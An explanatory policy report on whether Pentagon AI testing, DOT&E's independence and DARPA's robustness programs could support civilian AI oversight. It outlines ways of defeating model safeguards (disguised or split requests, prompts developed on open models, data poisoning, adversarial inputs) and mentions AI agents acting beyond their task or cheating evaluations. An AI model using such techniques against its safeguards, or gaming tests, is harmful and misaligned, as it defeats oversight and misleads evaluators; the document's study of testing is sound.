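# Pentagon AI Testing and Red-Teaming as a Resource for Civilian Oversight of AI

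## What military testers do and what civilian AI overseers need

The US Department of Defense, or Pentagon, tests the weapons, vehicles and software it buys before troops have to rely on them. Over decades of this work, it has built test ranges, a corps of test engineers and an independent test office. More recently, it has added offices, software tools and research programs for testing artificial intelligence. Civilian authorities started testing AI later and with fewer resources. They want to know what the strongest commercial systems can do, especially frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. But their methods are new, and federal authorities mostly depend on developers to grant access voluntarily. The question is therefore whether the Pentagon's methods, tools, people and facilities could help them.

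The Pentagon did something similar in the 1980s, when it published a series of computer security manuals called the Rainbow Series. The best known manual defined the grades that government evaluators used to rate commercial operating systems. Spring and Bawa, in *AI Red Teaming*, a post for the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, count the series as a major development in the history of security requirements. Frontier models are harder to grade, in large part because they lack the fairly clear job that an operating system has.

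### The vocabulary of testing

Test and evaluation means running a system under planned conditions and judging from the results whether it does what its buyer or user requires. Official texts about AI usually use the longer phrase "test, evaluation, verification and validation", or TEVV. Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether a system built to that specification serves the people who need it.

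In developmental testing of a shoulder-fired anti-tank missile, engineers check it against its technical specification. For example, they freeze the rocket motor to see whether it still ignites, or measure the distance at which the seeker can lock on to a target. In operational testing, ordinary soldiers use the same missile against a moving target, at night, in smoke, and wearing gloves. A missile can pass every engineering check and then fail here because the sight fogs over, or because tired soldiers need forty seconds for a step that the designers thought would take ten. In red-teaming, authorized people play the enemy and look for the easiest way to defeat the weapon, perhaps with a decoy or a jammer.

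If testing goes well, it produces assurance, which is evidence that justifies confidence in a system working as intended in the use it was built for. For a missile, assurance would be something like a hit rate, the conditions under which that rate holds, and the known ways to defeat the missile, but not a guarantee that it will hit.

NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes how British and American government testers measured how well Kimi K3, a Chinese language model, could attack software. In one test, ExploitBench, the model receives a vulnerability and has to build a complete exploit, meaning code that uses the flaw to attack. The testers reported the success rate with a 95% confidence interval, next to the rates of other models. This resembles developmental testing, because the task is fixed and the result is a number. A red team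 would instead try to get a model with its safeguards switched on to help with an attack, say by disguising the request or splitting it into harmless-looking pieces. Operational testing has no obvious counterpart, because "realistic conditions" for a public chatbot are whatever its users do with it.

Spring and Bawa use "AI red-teaming" more broadly, for any third-party evaluation of an AI system's safety and security. They also argue that AI testing needs no new discipline. AI is software, they reason, and software testers have long dealt with the troubles that people take to be peculiar to AI:

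- Ordinary software can kill. In 1986 flaws in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, led to several deaths. The cause was a race condition, an error in which operations run in the wrong order, and such errors are hard to reproduce and hard to trace to a line of code.
- It has to cope with situations that nobody scripted, as automatic brakes do when a pedestrian steps out onto a slick road.
- It can be erratic. In 2021 attackers could exploit a flaw in the popular web server NGINX in which a change to one or a few bytes of input could hand over the whole machine.

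This is persuasive about the habits of testing but less so about its content. Engineers of an automatic brake know what it is for, so they can list hazards, model the physics and choose a safety margin. Nobody can write such a list of hazards for a model that drafts wills, debugs code and answers questions about poisons. The habits would still be worth borrowing, because as of early 2026 consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations were "only beginning to emerge", according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

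### Who does what, and under which name

Four Pentagon bodies matter most. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the independent test office that Congress created in 1983, oversees the operational testing of major weapons, though Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff by about half in 2025. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which dates from 2022, leads the Pentagon's work on AI assurance, but its stated mission is to accelerate the adoption of data, analytics and AI "from the boardroom to the battlefield". The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds research but does not approve systems. The National Security Agency (NSA) handles signals intelligence and cybersecurity, and its head, General Joshua Rudd, also leads US Cyber Command. Matishak (2026), in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*, reported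 that Rudd was rebuilding the NSA around five centers, one of them for AI. According to the Department of War's *Overhaul of the DoW's Innovation Ecosystem*, CDAO, DARPA and the Test Resource Management Center, which looks after test ranges, belong to a group under Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. DOT&E is not part of that group.

The civilian tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI in June 2025, according to ARI's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists its current duties. The center is not a regulator, but it makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads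 unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and works on evaluation methods with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. It is also industry's main government contact for testing and is charged with guarding against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology.

The "Super Intelligence" in that page's title is a new name for artificial intelligence. President Donald Trump signed an executive order on 29 September 2026 to replace the older term, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) explains that the order relies on the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people set. A spam filter, for example, would meet that definition. Trump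 also gave the White House science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) points out that existing AI regulations stay as they are unless Congress legislates, and that researchers and companies typically use "superintelligence" only for hypothetical future systems that exceed human-level general intelligence.

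Several offices changed their names. The Pentagon renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office (SIO) on 13 November, and its programs continue, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). CAISI became CAISSI. The NSA's AI Security Center is now the Super Intelligence Security Center, and the NSA (2026) used that name when it joined in guidance on AI incidents in October. DOT&E and DARPA had no "AI" in their names to replace. Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force as a new body on 4 October, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026).

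The Pentagon has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, although a formal change requires an act of Congress. Usage remains mixed. Giella found both "SI" and "AI" on the websites of several departments, and NIST's page on the renamed center still lists the "Department of Defense" among its partners. The text below uses the older names (Pentagon, AI, CDAO and CAISI) because the statutes and most of the literature do.

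### A mission on one side, the public on the other

Civilian overseers of frontier models first need to know the worst things a model could help someone do, which testers call dangerous capabilities. One recent test for them is DualChem, a benchmark for chemistry risks that the company Scale made in partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). A benchmark score doesn't show how much a real person would gain from the model, so testers also try to measure uplift, typically by comparing people who work on a task with the model's help to people who work without it. NIST is taking comments on CAISI's draft guidance for such studies until February 2027.

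A dangerous capability matters less if nobody can access it, so overseers also need to know how strong the safeguards are, including the model's trained refusals, the filters around it and the monitoring of accounts. The useful measure is how much effort it takes to get past them. A safeguard that an amateur can bypass in ten minutes is weaker than one that takes a skilled team several weeks, even if both eventually fail.

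AI systems can also show unintended behavior, doing something nobody asked for even when no user wants harm. A system may take actions outside its task, or find a way to score well on a test without doing the work. CAISI's researchers have published a post on cheating in evaluations of AI agents, so they are aware of the problem, but their official brief is narrower. NIST's page mentions "covert, malicious behavior" only in connection with adversaries' systems. For evaluations under agreements with developers, it lists cyber, biological and chemical risks as examples.

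A military buyer starts with a specific task, a known group of users and a level of performance that counts as good enough. Suppose a Pentagon program manager wants a model to summarize intelligence reports. The manager needs to know whether it summarizes them accurately on the network where it will run, for the analysts who will use it, while an enemy may be feeding it false documents. If the model can also explain how to make a nerve agent, that hardly affects the purchase, because the analysts won't ask it to. If the same model were sold to the public, that ability might be the most important fact about it.

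A weak test for dangerous capabilities can make a model look safer than it is. The model will score low if the tester prompts it clumsily or gives it too little time or too few tools, and a low score on such a test is good news. In a mission test the good result is a high score, which the supplier has every reason to help the system reach. A buyer can therefore often rely on the supplier to bring out the system's best performance, but an overseer has to ask how hard the tester tried.

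Scale makes this worse. Suppose a red team makes 3,000 attempts to get a harmful answer and every attempt fails. A standard rule of thumb divides three by the number of attempts, which puts the true success rate below one in a thousand with 95% confidence. On a service that receives a million such attempts a day, up to a thousand could still succeed daily. The bound also holds only if the red team's attempts resemble the public's, and real attackers share whatever works. For ordinary benchmarks, NIST's statisticians similarly distinguish accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions, and the two can differ, ExecutiveGov reports.

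Military and civilian testing needs overlap. A hospital that buys a model is in the same position as a Pentagon program manager, and civilian guidance can help it too. NIST's August 2026 draft framework gives organizations a four-stage method for building evaluations around their own objectives, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). A model that exceeds its instructions is a problem in a command post as well as in a bank, and Pentagon red teams have good reason to study how an outsider might hijack one. Methods for those problems seem more likely to transfer to civilian oversight than methods that depend on a fixed mission.

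### Five questions for every case

Whether a particular piece of Pentagon testing can serve civilian oversight depends on the answers to five questions.

1. Does the method fit a general-purpose model? Many evaluation components suit only one application, as NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) acknowledges. A partial fit is possible. Testers can pick out one use, such as finding software flaws, and treat it as if it were a mission. They then learn about that use and little about the rest.

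2. Can civilians reuse the tools and facilities? Software is easy to share once the Pentagon publishes it, though a tool for testing image classifiers may be of little help with a chatbot. A test range, an isolated facility or network where people can try a dangerous system without affecting the outside world, has limited room and an owner with other priorities. Experienced staff are scarcer still, and some of what they know is classified.

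3. Who has access to the model, and by what right? A buyer can write access into a contract. CAISI relies on voluntary agreements, except where a developer releases the model's weights, the numbers that make it run, for anyone to download. It could assess the Chinese model GLM-5.2 in 2026 on that footing. The depth of access matters too. Testers who see only the public product can probe its safeguards, but to learn what the model underneath can do they usually need a version without them.

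4. Is the tester independent of the buyer and the user? An office that wants to field a system quickly has a reason to like its test results. CDAO, which both promotes AI and works on its assurance, is in that position. The NSA's case is odder, since a model that is good at hacking is a public danger and also, potentially, a useful instrument for an intelligence agency. For civilian purposes independence from the developer counts as well, and it is harder to keep up when the developer can withdraw access.

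5. Are the results published? Outsiders cannot check a test they cannot see. Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a response to the voluntary federal review of frontier models under Executive Order 14409, calls for "verifiable evidence" in place of institutional faith. The White House finalized its voluntary testing framework in August 2026 and had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Even basic facts can go missing: Vincent found that CDAO's redesigned website named only two of its officials. Full disclosure has a real cost here, because a detailed account of how a model helped build a weapon is itself of some help to a weapon builder. But a tester can keep the recipe secret and still publish the method in outline, the overall result and how hard the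 team tried.

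## The Pentagon's operational test office and its independence

In the early 1980s, each American armed service ran the operational tests of the weapons it wanted to buy. According to the National Academies, a 1971 law required the Pentagon to report operational test results to Congress, and the deputy secretary of defense told each service to assign the testing to a field command independent of the weapon's developers and users. But these commands still answered to the chief of their own service.

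The failures of two weapons did much to turn lawmakers against that arrangement. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), recounts how M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed embarrassingly in tests. Congress created DOT&E in 1983, after a Senate vote of 91 to 5 cited in a letter to Hegseth (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). In 1986, after unrealistic tests of the Bradley Fighting Vehicle, lawmakers added live-fire testing, in which testers attack a vehicle with real munitions to see whether it and its crew would survive.

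The military services still do most of the testing. DOT&E decides whether their test plans are good enough, observes the tests, and makes its own assessment of the results.

### From the oversight list to the production decision

If the shoulder-fired missile discussed earlier costs enough to count as a major program, the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* and PolicyRisk's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, an online copy of the law on the director's powers, set out what has to happen.

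1. DOT&E puts the missile on its oversight list. Programs above certain cost thresholds qualify automatically, and the director can add others.
2. The Army's test agency writes a test plan. Operational testing can't start until the director has approved the plan in writing, including its funding. The director also decides how many missiles the Army must buy for the test.
3. Soldiers fire the missiles. The director can send observers to the preparations and to the test, and can see any Pentagon record that the director considers necessary. The manufacturer's employees must stay out, except in jobs they would also do in combat, such as maintenance. A computer simulation alone doesn't count as a test.
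4. The director writes a report that answers two questions: was the testing adequate, and do the results confirm that the missile is effective and suitable for combat? The secretary of defense and the defense committees in Congress get exactly the same text. The secretary can attach comments but can't edit it.
5. The Pentagon decides whether to go beyond "low-rate initial production", the small early batches. It can't make that decision final until the committees have received the report.

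CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office* describes the last step as the office's "signoff", but the law requires only a report to Congress, not approval. The director can criticize a program in that report but can't stop it. The Pentagon can mass-produce a missile that the director thinks is useless, as long as Congress gets the report first. It can even send the missile to troops before the production decision, in which case the report has to follow as soon as practicable.

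The director of the Pentagon's operational test office needs to be able to speak freely, and much of the law protects that freedom. The president appoints a civilian to the job, with the Senate's consent and without regard to party. The director can communicate directly with the secretary of defense without anyone else's permission, and is independent of the officials who buy weapons. The director's only role in developmental testing is to give advice, so the office never has to evaluate its own engineering work. The president can fire the director but must tell both houses of Congress why.

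The director must also report on all this testing each year by 31 January and provide an unclassified version for Congress. The services may comment on the draft, but if they take too long, the director can publish the report without their comments.

### The manual for AI, and what it leaves out

DOT&E wrote rules for AI-enabled and autonomous systems in *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect in December 2024. A civilian evaluator would find much of it sensible.

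Its most useful rule is that developers and testers share one test set, so that they measure the model in the same way, while testers also keep an independent set that developers never see. The independent set must have no examples in common with the developers' data, and it must include unfamiliar conditions and faulty inputs, to guard against a model that has in effect memorized the developers' data.

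Testers should use the purchase contract to get the developer's training data, training settings and the model itself, including its trained parameters. They have to check whether users can predict what the system will do and notice when it goes wrong. They also have to attack it, for example by poisoning its data or feeding it inputs designed to fool it. A "model card" lists the system's intended uses, measured performance and known limits. Before the system goes into service, the program manager has to define which changes will require retesting.

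But the manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples, such as photographs in which people have marked the tanks. It doesn't apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Frontier models are generative, and developers typically train them with reinforcement learning, so the manual excludes them for both reasons. DOT&E said it would extend the rules once test procedures for these systems matured.

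The exclusion fits the rest of the manual, which counts an AI capability as reliable only if it has "explicit, well-defined uses". Other testers are cautious even about simpler AI. In the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, the Pentagon's developmental test office says the necessary methods and tools are still emerging. The think tank CNAS (2025) warns that technical scores may not correlate directly with operational performance. In DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), acting director Carroll Quade promised to overhaul the Pentagon's test policy, guidance and manuals, so the rules may change soon.

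### How many clean trials are enough

Missiles are expensive, and a test may get only twenty of them. How much can twenty hits in a row prove?

Call the true failure rate p. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs that chance to be 5% or less:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

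By this calculation, showing a failure rate below 1% takes 299 trials without a failure. Showing a rate below 0.1% takes 2,995, close to the 3,000 from the rule of thumb. If one trial fails, the tester needs 473 trials in total to show a rate below 1%. Twenty shots without a failure show only that the missile fails less than about 14% of the time.

Weapons testers therefore have to learn more from each shot. DOT&E promotes a technique called design of experiments, in which testers vary several conditions at once according to a plan. By choosing the right combinations of range, light and target speed, they can learn something about the effect of each from a few dozen shots.

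Test results for language models are hard to interpret, even though the testing itself looks easier because a computer can send 2,995 prompts in an afternoon.

The test result describes only the version of the model that was tested. If the developer then makes a small update, the old trials probably still provide some evidence about the new version, but the formula can't be used to calculate how much. Repeating the tests takes little effort if a program can run and score them. But if each trial takes a skilled red-teamer an hour, 2,995 trials are about a year and a half of work for one person. With monthly updates, the overseer would need around 18 people working full time on this one claim.

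The number also depends on which prompts the testers choose, and a public chatbot has no fixed list of uses to guide them. If 1% of users' questions concern drug doses, and the chatbot gets half of those wrong and everything else right, its overall failure rate is 0.5%. A test of 299 typical questions would include about three on doses, and there is a 22% chance that it would find no failures at all. In that case the tester would correctly report a failure rate below 1%, but a user asking about an insulin dose would still have a 50% chance of getting a wrong answer.

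Attackers are an even bigger problem because they don't pick inputs at random. Suppose one prompt in a million gets past a model's safeguards. A random test of 2,995 prompts has about a 0.3% chance of including one, but an attacker who searches until they find one can reuse it, and the safeguard may then fail nearly every time. A red team that searches the same way is more likely than a random test to find the weakness, but each attempt builds on the last, so the trials aren't independent and the formula doesn't apply.

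Military enemies adapt too, but an enemy has to build a jammer and get it near the missile, while someone attacking a chatbot can try a thousand wordings for almost nothing. For frontier models, the number of trials without a failure is worth publishing only with the version tested, the source of the prompts and how hard the testers tried to find a failure.

### The cuts of May 2025

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered cuts to the office. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), allowed it 30 civilian positions, 15 military personnel and at most one senior executive. Hegseth also ordered all contractor support to end within seven days and said the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

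Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* (2025) reported that the office's staff fell from about 94 to 46, or by half. Auditors later found that authorized civilian positions had dropped from 126 to 30, or by about three quarters. Only 106 of the 126 were filled at the time, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

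The office lost more contractors than civil servants, somewhere between 100 and 200. Contractors almost certainly accounted for most of the $300 million too, since the salaries of a hundred or so civil servants add up to far less than that. Many of the contractors worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a government-funded nonprofit research center. IDA's president told employees that it could not keep its staff at current levels without the work, CBS News reported.

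Hegseth argued that the office had taken on redundant work that the law didn't require, and that this slowed the delivery of weapons. The Pentagon added that the change would return DOT&E to its proper role as an overseer and put more trust in the services.

The case for scaling back the office has some merit. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary who valued the office's work, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that its scope had grown over the years, that it was "burdensome", and that scaling it back might make some sense. Greg Zacharias, once the office's chief scientist, agreed that it did work the law didn't require, such as outreach on new testing technologies, which he said the services lacked the staff to do. That outreach matters for AI, where testing methods are still immature. One of the two directorates that the office closed had handled strategic initiatives, policy and emerging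 technologies, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

The critics mainly replied that the services can't be trusted to check themselves. William LaPlante, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer under President Biden, said that a service's own test agency may lack the clout to get a problem fixed, whereas Congress and the press pay attention to DOT&E. The office's annual report for 2024 alone ran to 498 pages, and Robert Behler, who led the office in Trump's first term, doubted that 30 people could do everything the law requires.

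*Warren to Hegseth* (2025), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, complained that Hegseth had produced no study to justify the cuts to the operational test office. It also listed faults the test office had caught, including a defect in a Marine Corps helmet that posed a serious risk of injury or death.

*Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) cites sources who said that DOT&E's plans to oversee testing of Golden Dome, Trump's missile defense project, at least partly triggered the cuts. If so, the office lost most of its staff partly because it planned to do its job. But the sources are anonymous, and the memo gives other reasons.

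Congress pushed back gently in December 2025. It told the secretary to request enough money for the director to fulfill the office's legal duties and explicitly allowed the director to hire research centers such as IDA, but it didn't set a minimum number of staff.

### What the auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Weapon Systems Testing* (June 2026) that the test office's authorized civilian positions had recovered to 45 by January 2026. The cyber program had nine positions, down from ten before the cuts, while land warfare had five, down from nineteen.

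The action officers, who each follow a set of weapons, told the auditors that they now had more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. Electronic warfare was one of the gaps in expertise. The officers thought these changes made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls.

The oversight list also shrank in 2025, from 265 programs to 173, after holding between 237 and 266 in each fiscal year from 2021 to 2024. DOT&E removed some programs because they had finished testing, been canceled or been merged with others, and some because it decided that oversight was no longer necessary. POGO compared the public lists from May and July 2025 and found that the office, which was created partly because of the M16, had stopped overseeing operational tests of the Army's new standard rifle.

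Faster purchasing routes are another gap. Only 15 of roughly 110 programs on the "middle tier" pathway, which skips many of the usual steps, were on the list in February 2026. Action officers worried the services might use this pathway to avoid testing.

The finding most relevant to a new civilian office is that DOT&E's action officers lost access to the Pentagon's raw test data for about two months. IDA managed the data for DOT&E, and the contract work stopped just as the officers were taking over programs from departed colleagues. DOT&E had a legal right to all the data it needed but no practical way to get at the collection during those two months. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the Pentagon needs its own repository.

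The figures on positions and programs come from the office's own records and are reliable enough. The warning about risk rests largely on what the remaining staff told the auditors, and they are overworked, which gives them reasons to stress the danger. GAO also found that the changes had streamlined some processes. It did not identify a defective weapon that the office had missed, though a year is probably too short for one to show up.

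On 30 July 2026 DOT&E took down the links to 25 years of its annual reports, which had been the easiest way for the public to follow its work. POGO reported the removal and has put copies online. Director Amy Henninger ordered it because other countries could use AI to find American weaknesses in the reports, according to Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, which relays a Bloomberg story. The worry has some basis, since AI is good at combining scattered facts, but the reports were unclassified and people had been downloading them for years. POGO also points to a law that requires the Pentagon to post its mandatory reports to Congress on a public website.

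### What a civilian office could copy

The office's staff are the least promising resource it offers for civilian oversight of AI. The office can't cover all the programs on its own oversight list, so it has few people to lend, and most of them have expertise in weapons rather than language models. The contractors who lost their work in 2025 might be a better source of recruits for CAISI, at least for test design and statistics.

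The methods are more useful. Secret test sets, model cards and agreed triggers for retesting make sense for frontier models, and CAISI could adopt them without the Pentagon's help. CAISI would still lack a procedure for testing a general-purpose model, because DOT&E has not published one.

The office's legal design is the most valuable part, and in one respect the easiest to copy, because it needs no test range, security clearance or Pentagon budget. Congress could write similar rules for a civilian tester.

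| Rule for DOT&E | Possible civilian version | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The director approves test plans in advance | The overseer agrees the tests and the effort with the developer before they start | Plans can go out of date within weeks |
| The director can see all necessary records | The overseer has a legal right to test the model without its safeguards | Developers will want to protect trade secrets |
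| The manufacturer can't take part in the test | The developer gives technical help but doesn't run or score the tests | Developers often know best how to get full performance from a model |
| Congress gets the same report as the secretary | Congress gets the same report as the commerce secretary | Some findings could help attackers |
| Full production waits for the report | Wide release, or federal purchase, waits for the report | Delaying a private product needs new legal authority |

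The last row is the hardest because a rule that made a company wait before releasing a model would be regulation, and CAISI is not a regulator. When the Pentagon waits for DOT&E, the government is delaying only its own purchase. Congress could start with federal purchases, where the government is also the customer.

Even a rule for commercial releases could be fairly light if it followed DOT&E's example. The overseer would only have to report, before the release, what it had found and how thoroughly it had looked. It wouldn't have to certify that the model was safe, which nobody currently knows how to do with much confidence.

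A single report before release also suits a missile better than a model that changes every month. Congress has made a similar judgment about military software. Under a December 2025 law, which PolicyRisk's *Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs* reproduces, new software programs no longer need initial operational testing, and the director can't require advance approval of their tests. In return, the director gets unrestricted access to the raw test data of the programs under oversight and evaluates them throughout their lives. Continuous access seems a better fit for frontier models, but no decision has to wait for the director's opinion, so that opinion becomes easier to ignore.

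The experience of 2025 mostly suggests that independence on paper has value. In his memo, Hegseth told the office to drop its "non-statutory" functions and keep its core statutory one. The functions that Congress had written into law survived, at least formally, while those that rested on custom were the first to go. CAISI has much less protection, since Lutnick could change its predecessor's name and mission by his own decision.

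But the law protected the director's right to report findings much better than the resources needed to reach them. It required "sufficient" staff, and a secretary of defense could decide that 30 was sufficient. A civilian version should therefore specify a minimum staff or a multi-year budget, and give the office its own copy of the test data. It should also have a second body, such as GAO, publish the reports, so that the office can't take them all down by itself.

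## DARPA's research on robustness, red-teaming and guarantees

DOT&E left generative AI out of its test manual because it was waiting for test procedures to mature. Some of the research that could help comes from DARPA, which typically works years ahead of the rest of the Pentagon.

Three DARPA programs bear directly on testing AI. GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), which began with a call for proposals in 2019 and wound down in 2024, studied inputs designed to fool a model. SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), launched in 2025, uses a red team to attack autonomous military vehicles in the field. AI Quantified looks for mathematics that would let testers predict how a model will perform on questions they haven't asked it. GARD and SABER mostly concern models that interpret images and other sensor data, while AI Quantified concerns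 generative models, including language models.

### GARD and the arms race over images

DARPA (2019) introduced GARD with the example of a slightly altered stop sign that a self-driving car's software reads as a 45 mph speed limit, though a person would still read it correctly. Researchers had also found that they could fool image classifiers with changes too small for people to notice.

DARPA's 2019 call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)*, describes an arms race in which researchers soon found ways around each new defense. Many suspected that defending a model was much harder than attacking it, and some theoretical work suggested that successful attacks were inevitable. Most existing defenses worked against only one or a few attacks, so DARPA planned a four-year program to find defenses against whole classes of attack.

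It first had to spell out what an attacker might know and do, which testers call a threat model. GARD's threat models differed mainly on these points:

- **Timing.** In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the data from which the model learns. In an inference-time attack, the attacker leaves the model alone and manipulates what it sees in use.
- **Knowledge.** A white-box attacker has the full details of the model, including its weights. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. A blind attacker can't even do that, and has to prepare the attack on some other model and hope that it also works on the target.
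- **Place.** The attacker can alter a digital image or, with a sticker for example, the physical object in front of the camera.

DARPA was interested in blind attacks because they get around any defense that relies only on keeping the model secret. The same worry applies to closed frontier models, since an attacker can develop a prompt on a downloadable language model and then try it on a closed one. All of these distinctions carry over to language models with little change. Civilian testers can also use them to decide what access to request, since a white-box attack requires the weights.

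### Accuracy under attack

Ordinary accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model gets right. To measure accuracy under attack, the tester first fixes a set of permitted changes, such as every change that shifts each pixel's brightness by no more than 3%. An input then counts as correct only if the model gets it right after every change in that set. For n inputs xᵢ with correct answers yᵢ, a model f, and a set S of permitted changes δ:

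accuracy under attack = (1/n) · Σᵢ min over δ in S of [f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ]

The square bracket equals 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A single permitted change that causes a wrong answer therefore reduces the score for that input to 0.

A crude tank detector might take three brightness readings (a, b and c) from a picture, each between 0 and 1, and calculate the score 2a + b − c − 1. It reports a tank if the score is above zero. A tester shows it five pictures of tanks, and the rules let an attacker change each reading by up to 0.1. The most damaging attack lowers a and b and raises c by 0.1 each, which reduces the score by 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.4.

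| Picture | Score without attack | Lowest score if one reading changes | Lowest score if all three change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank 1 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Tank 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Tank 3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Tank 4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Tank 5 | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 60% |

The detector is 80% accurate normally and 60% accurate under attack. But a careless tester who changes only one reading at a time can't lower any score by more than 0.2. All of that tester's attacks on the fourth tank fail, so the tester reports 80% accuracy under attack.

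This is why a failed attack doesn't prove that a model is robust. Testers try only some of the permitted changes, so the accuracy they measure is an upper limit on its worst-case accuracy. Simple arithmetic finds the worst case for the tank detector, but nobody can generally calculate it for a large neural network. Testers have to search for it instead, and a poor search makes the model seem more robust than it is. For some networks, researchers can also prove a lower limit, but usually only for very small changes.

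The figure also depends on which changes the tester permits. Suppose an attacker puts black tape over the part of the tank that supplies reading a. Then a is 0, and the score can't rise above zero whatever b and c are. The unchanged detector misses every tank, so its accuracy under attack is 0%.

DARPA knew about this weakness. In 2019, adversarial training was a promising defense, in which developers train a model on the most damaging altered inputs they can find. DARPA noted that this works against any attack whose changes to the input stay within the chosen size limit, but not against attacks that exceed the limit or for which that measure of size is irrelevant.

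### How GARD scored a defense

DARPA's main score was the share of lost accuracy that a defense recovered. Suppose a model gets 80% of images right without an attack, 20% under attack, and 50% under the same attack with a new defense. The attack lowered accuracy by 60 percentage points and the defense recovered 30 of them, so the defense scores 0.5. The targets for images rose from above 0.3 in GARD's first phase to above 0.7 in the second and 0.95 in the third. In this example, a score of 0.95 would mean 77% accuracy under attack.

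Another score compared the new defense with an existing one, and DARPA's final target for sound and video was a hundredfold improvement. A defense can't normally recover more than the whole loss, so this target made sense only if existing defenses recovered less than about 1% of it.

A simpler measure is the gap between a model's accuracy without an attack and its accuracy under attack with the defense in place. DARPA warned that a weak attack could make this number look good, so a drop of only five points doesn't necessarily show that the defense is excellent.

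Two of DARPA's rules also matter for civilian testing. DARPA didn't let the same organization build both a defense and the testbed, and it planned for a separate government evaluator to run the evaluations. That is more separation than many AI developers have when they test their own safeguards. But GARD relied on published attacks, which evaluators could adapt and combine. Inventing new attacks was out of scope, so even a perfect score would have been little evidence that a defense could withstand one.

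In March 2024 Matt Turek, a deputy office director at DARPA, called GARD's defenses "state-of-the-art", according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). He was comparing them with other defenses and gave no figures, so we can't tell from his comment whether GARD came anywhere near 0.95.

### The tools GARD left behind

GARD's most lasting product may be its public software. Researchers from Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research assembled a collection of tools that DARPA (2021) made available to everyone. The main tool is Armory, a testbed on which researchers can run a defense against known attacks and repeat the test under different conditions. Armory draws many of its attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an existing programming library that GARD helped extend. The collection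 also includes APRICOT, images for testing whether printed patches fool object detectors in real scenes.

The last item, supplied by Google's researchers, is a set of "test dummies", defenses that use common ideas and that their makers know are broken. Trainees try to work out how each one fails. Bruce Draper, who then led GARD, wanted to teach people to evaluate defenses properly, because researchers often believed that a defense would stop many attacks when a minor variation could defeat it. He compared the field to cryptography, where experts publish their designs so that others can try to break them.

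By March 2024 DARPA had given some of GARD's tools to CDAO, which could adapt them to military uses and has since released test tools of its own. DefenseScoop reported that the Pentagon had requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the program was ending. Much of the software was already available to civilian testers. Its use to them was limited, though, because most of it was for models that classify images or sounds.

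### Prompts have no natural size

The limit on image changes gives testers a definite worst case to test against, at least in principle. It also settles the right answer. If nobody can see the change, a picture of a tank still shows a tank, and any other answer is a mistake.

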